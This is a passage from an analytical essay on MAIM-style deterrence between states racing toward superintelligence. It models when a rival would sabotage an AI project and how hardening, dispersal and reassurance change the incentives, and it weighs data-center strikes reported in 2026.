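| A has begun an intelligence recursion | 80% | 50% | 20% | 80 | 60 |
| The same, but A could rebuild quickly | 80% | 10% | 20% | 80 | 92 |
| The same, but A would probably retaliate | 80% | 50% | 60% | 80 | 100 |

B strikes only in the third case, where it is fairly sure of the danger, expects the attack to work and doesn't much fear the response. Those beliefs make its threat credible and also make a first strike tempting.

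The threat can deter A only if B's estimate of the danger depends on what A does. With s at 50 percent and w at 20 percent, B strikes once q passes 40 percent. If B puts q at 10 percent while A respects the line and 80 percent once A crosses it, A has a strong reason to respect it. If B can't tell whether A has crossed the line and puts q at 50 percent either way, it attacks in both cases, so A gains nothing by holding back. Poor visibility weakens deterrence even if B is fully willing to strike.

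Fear of being attacked first makes an attack more likely. Arnold describes a spiral in which each side wants to strike first because it expects the other to strike. Suppose that, in the second case in the table, B also sees a 15 percent chance of war even if it waits. B's expected loss is now 45 if it waits and still 35 if it strikes, so it attacks a project it would otherwise have left alone. The RAND researchers warned of this kind of instability when they wrote of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

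Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the race to superintelligence creates this danger with or without MAIM. They have a point, since a frightened government could bomb a data center even if nobody had proposed MAIM. Their measures for communication and inspection would lower the risk, but encouraging states to build more ways of attacking AI projects could raise it, because governments are more tempted to attack when they think an attack is more likely to work.

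### Hardening, dispersal and secrecy

The same calculation can test the claim that hardening provokes an early strike. Suppose B puts q at 50 percent, s at 50 percent and w at 20 percent. B's expected loss is 45 if it strikes now and 50 if it never strikes. If B can also wait six months and find out for certain whether the project is dangerous, waiting is its best choice. It would then strike only if the project was dangerous, which lowers its expected loss to 0.5 × (50 + 20), or 35.

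Now suppose A starts moving the project into a mountain, so that in six months a strike would remove only 10 percent of the danger. By then, B would not strike even a project it knew to be dangerous, because it would lose 110 by striking and 100 by doing nothing. B's expected loss is therefore 50 if it waits and 45 if it strikes at once, so striking at once becomes its best choice. But if A had finished the mountain site before B noticed, B would leave it alone, because its expected loss would be 65 if it struck and 50 if it did not.

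On these numbers, a rival would have reason to attack while defenses are being built, but not once they are finished. That supports Hendrycks and colleagues' warning about drastic hardening, since a tunnel would take years to dig and a rival could watch the work by satellite. The argument is weaker against defenses that go up quickly or change little, such as nets over the chillers. Dispersal is also less provocative, because companies have ordinary commercial reasons to run many sites.

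Mazarr prefers a world in which such attacks can't succeed. Mazarr argues that MAIM reverses the logic of the Cold War, when peace depended on neither side being able to disarm the other by striking first. He proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects, while hiding, dispersing and defending their own. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also aims to deter conflict by making the AI industry more resilient.

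The two sides disagree mainly about what superintelligence would do. If it could disarm a nuclear power, a protected AI project would resemble a missile shield. Mazarr expects AI to advance gradually and unevenly, with no single moment at which one country can dominate another. If so, a protected data center would be no more threatening than a protected power station. Nobody can yet show which view is right, and a government that believes AI could bring sudden dominance may act on that belief even if it is wrong.

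Sabotage may also become harder with use. Barnett and Scher ask whether each side would fix the weaknesses that earlier attacks revealed until no methods of sabotage were left. They also suggest that states might agree not to put data centers in bunkers or on submarines. Such a ban would keep the sites vulnerable to attack, but a government would need to be very confident in the rest of the arrangement before signing.

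### Shared disaster and reassurance

A government might hold back without any threat if it feared losing control of its own AI. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that this fear does nothing to restrain a race already under way. In Tan's model, two players decide whether to deploy a powerful AI first. The AI is safe with probability π and worth V if it is. Deploying it costs I, and an unsafe AI costs each player D, whoever deployed it. The second player gets a share S of the value. The payoffs are

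first player: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

second player: SπV − (1 − π)D

The disaster term is the same whether a player goes first or second, so it cancels when the player compares the two. Each player wants to deploy once V exceeds I / ((1 − 2S)π), however large D is.

Tan contrasts this with a nuclear first strike, where waiting avoids the disaster. If π is now the chance that the strike succeeds, the attacker needs V to exceed (I + (1 − π)D) / π. With I = 1, D = 100, S = 0 and π = 0.5, the threshold is 2 for deploying AI and 102 for a nuclear strike.

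D cancels out only because Tan's model assumes that the rival will deploy anyway. The model does not include sabotage. If it did, the size of D would matter again, because a state that could stop its rival could also avoid the disaster. Fear of an uncontrolled AI might do little to make a government stop its own project but give it a strong reason to attack someone else's.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, are more hopeful. In their model, two countries choose between pausing and racing, and racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. If both consider loss of control bad enough, each prefers to pause, or at least to pause if the other does. Racing is hardest to avoid when the countries are nearly level. A smaller advantage for the winner makes a pause easier to sustain. Their model doesn't include sabotage either, but a threat that reliably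 kept the winner from using its lead would presumably also make a pause easier to sustain.

Reassurance could reduce the temptation to strike. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, suggest that the United States try to convince its rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. The two main difficulties they see are that a promise made today would have to hold when the United States was far more powerful, and that a later government might want different things.

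But partial reassurance can be enough. In the third case in the table, B would not attack if American promises and inspections reduced its estimate of the danger from 80 percent to just under 40 percent. Patell and Guest likewise argue that rivals who are already unsure whether domination is possible need less persuading.

### What the strikes of 2026 add

Wildeford and Delaney wrote in 2025 that people considered missile attacks on data centers unacceptable. Since then, Iran, Russia and Ukraine have all openly launched such attacks, so governments at war are willing to do it.

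Willingness to attack data centers during a war is weak evidence of willingness to do so in peacetime. Russia and Ukraine had been fighting for years, and Iran was already firing hundreds of drones and missiles at the UAE when it hit Amazon's sites. The added risk of war, w, was therefore close to zero, and a strike could seem worthwhile even for a modest gain. An American or Chinese leader considering the first attack of a war would face a much higher w.

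The attackers also had other aims. None demanded that anyone stop training a model, so the strikes are no evidence of whether states could agree on a red line or recognize when a rival had crossed it.

Ukraine's attack on Yandex is the closest precedent for the MAIM scenario. A country without nuclear weapons hit two sites that housed a nuclear power's AI supercomputers, and Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons, so a nuclear arsenal evidently doesn't protect every data center. But Ukraine had already struck Russian refineries and air bases, and losing a few thousand older chips would not have endangered the Russian state. Destroying a frontier AI campus in Indiana during peacetime would be a far greater escalation.

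The sequence of attacks gives some support to the view that victims will retaliate. Ukraine struck Yandex about two weeks after Russia began its sustained campaign against data centers in Kyiv. The reprisal did not stop Russia, which was still claiming such strikes in December.

Iran's threat to destroy Stargate UAE is even harder to interpret. There appears to be no report that Iran has hit the campus. Outsiders cannot tell whether the threat influenced American decisions about Iranian power plants, because a threat that works often leaves no more evidence than one that has no effect.

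After being attacked, the UAE and Russia turned to dispersal and underground sites because they now expect more attacks. An American or Chinese developer that lost a campus would have the same reason to protect the next one, so the threat of sabotage would probably weaken each time a state carried it out.
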